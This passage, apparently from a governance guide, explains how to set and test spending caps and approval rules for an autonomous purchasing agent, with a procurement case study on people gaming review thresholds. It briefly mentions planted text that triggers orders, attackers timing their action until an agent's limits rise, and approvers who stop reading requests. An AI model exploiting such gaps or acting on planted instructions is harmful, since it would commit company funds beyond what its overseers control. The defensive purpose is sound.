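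Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes software for controlling agents, point out a harder problem. If people approved the agent's actions, its record shows how well the agent and its reviewers performed together, but greater autonomy removes the reviewers. Mistakes can also go unnoticed. If the buyer spots only half of the wrong orders, the error rate could be 2% even after 300 orders with no known errors.

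An agent's record is even weaker evidence of how it will behave under new conditions. Three hundred orders for paper and toner, mostly from the same few suppliers, amount to fewer than 300 independent tests, and little can be learned from them about how the agent would buy laptops. A new model may make different mistakes, so the count of orders should restart when the model changes. An attacker can also wait to act until the agent has more money to spend.

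Even at a low error rate of 0.5%, an agent that took 1,000 actions would make five mistakes on average and would almost certainly make at least one. Taneja and Weber never let an agent do certain things alone, such as deleting a code repository or changing access rights, however good its record, because those actions can't be undone.

### A request to double the purchasing agent's cap

If the purchasing agent has placed 300 correct orders since it began paying for them itself, and the head of purchasing asks to raise the agent's daily cap from $9,000 to $18,000, the finance director should refuse.

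The agent normally spends $6,000 a day, and ordinary orders should almost never reach the present cap. Doubling the cap would bring the company little benefit and would double the amount the agent could commit because of a fault before it stopped.

The record of 300 orders is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the cap exists mainly to stop rare faults that affect many orders at once. Evidence about those faults depends on the number of days observed, and the 300 orders cover only seven full days. Seven days without such a fault can't rule out a 35% chance of one on any given day, though the true chance is surely much lower.

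The answer could change if the company grew. At 60 orders a day, average spending would reach $9,000 and the old cap would stop the agent constantly. The standard deviation of a day's total would be about $1,007, so a cap of $12,500 would leave roughly the same margin as before. The finance director could agree to that on these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Need | Order records show that ordinary spending has outgrown the cap |
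| Record | No more than 12 wrong orders in 2,500, counted from an agreed date, and every limit test passed in the past month |
| Consent | The finance director signs; the head of purchasing can ask but not approve |
| Trial | $12,500 for 20 working days, then back to $9,000 unless the finance director signs again |
| Reversal | Software restores the $9,000 cap at once if a limit test fails or planted text causes an order |

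A request to give an agent more autonomy needs evidence about the specific actions it would allow. If the head of purchasing had asked to let the agent place orders above $500 without approval, only about 15 of the 300 orders would have been relevant, and a buyer had approved all of them.

A trial can also give the company time to prepare for the next step. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025 for its own staff only, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. During that phase it built central logging and tested the controls for such connections. It then began extending access to developers in other agencies, and planned to add vendors and contractors later.

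### When people aim for the threshold

A team that wants to avoid a review may be able to adjust its answers until its score falls just below the cut-off. Public procurement offers good evidence that people do this. Palguta and Pertold (*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, 2017) studied a Czech reform of July 2006 that let public bodies avoid an open auction if they expected a contract to cost less than a set limit. For construction, the limit was 20 million koruna (about $1 million). Below it, officials could choose which firms to invite, as long as they invited at least five. Their own agencies estimated the cost, and firms could bid more than the estimate.

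An earlier version of the study, in Palguta's dissertation, *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules* (2016), covers more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. Palguta and Pertold grouped them by expected cost, fitted a smooth curve and looked for an excess just below the limits. They found 581 more construction contracts, 501 more service contracts and 282 more goods contracts there than the curve predicted. The total excess of 1,364 was 11% of all contracts that agencies awarded under the new procedure.

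A smooth curve can mislead because officials like round numbers, so Palguta and Pertold also compared the contracts with those from before the reform. The number of construction contracts in the last 250,000 koruna below the limit had still risen by 156%. The spike also stayed at 20 million koruna while prices changed, which makes it unlikely that agencies simply needed many projects of that size.

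Construction contracts just below the limit became roughly three times as likely to go to firms with hidden owners. The data do not cover the quality of the work or administrative costs, so they can't show whether the public lost out overall.

*Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) reports a jump at a Hungarian threshold similar to the Czech one. In Italian public works, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found manipulation in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones. The manipulation reduced the number of bidders but improved some other outcomes, so a value just below a limit does not prove bad intent.

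AI risk scores probably create a similar temptation when teams rate their own projects. In Canada's assessment, a single mitigation point can lower a project's level. Scores may be even easier to adjust than cost estimates, since no invoice later shows that they were wrong. But the Czech figures can't show how often AI teams give in to the temptation. A corrupt official can gain money, while an AI team usually gains only time, and the Czech Republic ranked among the worst countries for favouritism by officials in 2011, at 123rd of 142.

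Most companies have too few projects to fit a curve to the scores, but they can compare how many projects fall just below and just above a cut-off. Suppose 12 projects score 46% to 50%, just below a cut-off, and three score 51% to 55%. If a project were equally likely to fall in either range, 12 or more of the 15 would fall in the lower one only about 2% of the time. The imbalance is a reason to look further, though it may only mean that low scores are more common. Someone outside the teams could rescore the 12 projects without seeing the original answers.

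Other patterns across the company can also have either a harmless or a worrying cause:

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no project is in the top tier | The company uses AI only for minor tasks | The form misses serious uses, or teams split or hide them | Rate ten projects again from scratch, and search payment and login records for unregistered agents |
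| An approver never refuses | The agent is nearly always right | The approver isn't reading the requests | Plant harmless but wrong requests |
| An agent reaches its cap every week | Ordinary demand has grown | A fault keeps recurring, or staff treat the cap as a budget to use up | Examine the orders before each stop |
| An agent never comes near its cap | The cap is there for rare faults | The cap is too high to help, or its counter is broken | Compare it with the busiest normal day, and test it |

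For the purchasing agent, a year without a stop would be normal. Weekly stops would be a problem even if every order were sound, because the person who restarts the agent would soon do so without looking for the cause. Raising the cap after each stop would end the interruptions, but eventually the cap would be too high to limit a real fault.
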